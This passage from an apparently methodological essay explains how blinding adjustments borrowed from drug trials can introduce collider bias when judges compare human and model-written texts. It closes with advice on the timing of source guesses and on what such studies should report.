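Repeating this for other rates of correct guessing produces the correct guess rate curve, which shows how the apparent effect grows as blinding gets worse. In simulated trials of a useless drug that patients had high hopes for, the ordinary analysis gave a significant result 78% of the time and the adjusted analysis 3% of the time. When the drug had a true effect of 3 points, the ordinary estimate was 5.69 and the adjusted estimate was 3.04.

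In the real trial, microdosing had seemed to improve five outcomes, including mood and creativity. Only the improvement in energy remained significant after adjustment, and it shrank from 11.5 points to 6.8. The adjustment made little difference to the results for cognitive performance, which a computer had measured.

An evaluator could apply the same steps to texts by replacing drug and placebo with model and human. However, the simulations assume that people guess from side effects, whereas judges of texts can also guess from quality. In the next example, beliefs have no effect on scores. The model writes 100 texts, 70 of them good, and people write 100, 40 of them good. Good texts score 6 and weak ones score 4. Judges think models write better, so they attribute every good text to the model and every weak one to a person.

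| | Guessed right | Guessed wrong | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's texts | 70 texts, average 6 | 30 texts, average 4 | 5.4 |
| Human texts | 60 texts, average 4 | 40 texts, average 6 | 4.8 |
| Model's lead | 2 | −2 | 0.6 |

The judges here have no bias and the true lead is 0.6 points, but neither the right guesses nor the wrong guesses give a lead close to that. Weighting the two groups equally, as the correct guess rate method does, gives a lead of about 0.01. Comparing only texts that judges attributed to the same source gives exactly zero, because every text in such a group is equally good. The adjustment therefore removes a real difference in quality.

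Sorting texts by judges' guesses about their source creates misleading comparisons, because both style and quality affect those guesses. Statisticians call this collider bias. A collider is anything that two or more causes affect. Suppose judges think people write better than the model, and the model's texts contain obvious stock phrases. A human text of average quality will easily pass as human, but a model's text will pass only if it is unusually good. The model's texts that judges call human will therefore make its writing look better than it is overall.

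Szigeti and colleagues warn that their method can hide a real benefit if patients guessed their treatment because they felt better. To check for this, they asked participants the reasons for their guesses. The main clue was physical or perceptual sensations for 55% and mental or psychological benefits for 23%. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* shows that sorting patients by belief can make a helpful drug look harmful, and that a related resampling method, published by Szigeti and Heifets in 2024, can also produce an estimate with the wrong sign. It proposes measuring whatever influences both the patients' hopes and their recovery, and adjusting for it. For texts, the most important of those influences is quality, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

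### When to ask for the guess

If judges guess before scoring, the question may prompt them to look for a machine and mark it down. If they guess afterwards, they may base the guess on their score. Chen and colleagues found that people were more likely to call work human if they liked it, whichever judgment came first, so changing the order does not show which judgment caused the other. In the poetry data, where ratings came first, each extra point for a poem was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance that the reader called it human. In a test with 50 pictures, where people named their favourite last, they were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite.

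For a long text, the evaluator can have judges read only the opening paragraph, before they have seen most of the argument, and then guess whether a human or a model wrote it. Early guesses will depend more on style, though even one paragraph shows some quality. A separate group should make these guesses, so that being asked about the source does not affect the scores.

The evaluator can then use the guesses only to calculate how often judges attribute each source's texts to a model, and combine those rates with a label effect from a randomised experiment. This avoids collider bias because the evaluator doesn't sort scores by guess. The method still assumes that the judges who guessed and the judges who scored would have formed similar beliefs about the source.

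### What a study should report

Researchers who comment on an MDMA trial in *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* want others to record participants' guesses and expectations throughout a study, not only at the end, and to ask what gave the treatment away. For a comparison of human and model writing, a report should include:

- Judges' experience with models, including how often they use them for writing and which source they expected to do better.
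- Guesses by source, with separate counts for human and model texts, results for individual judges, their confidence, and when they answered.
- Judges' reasons for their guesses, in their own words, sorted into style, quality and anything else that gave the source away.
- Differences in style between the sources, such as length, formatting and favoured words, and any changes that an editor made.
- Results with and without each control, starting with the raw scores for the unedited texts.
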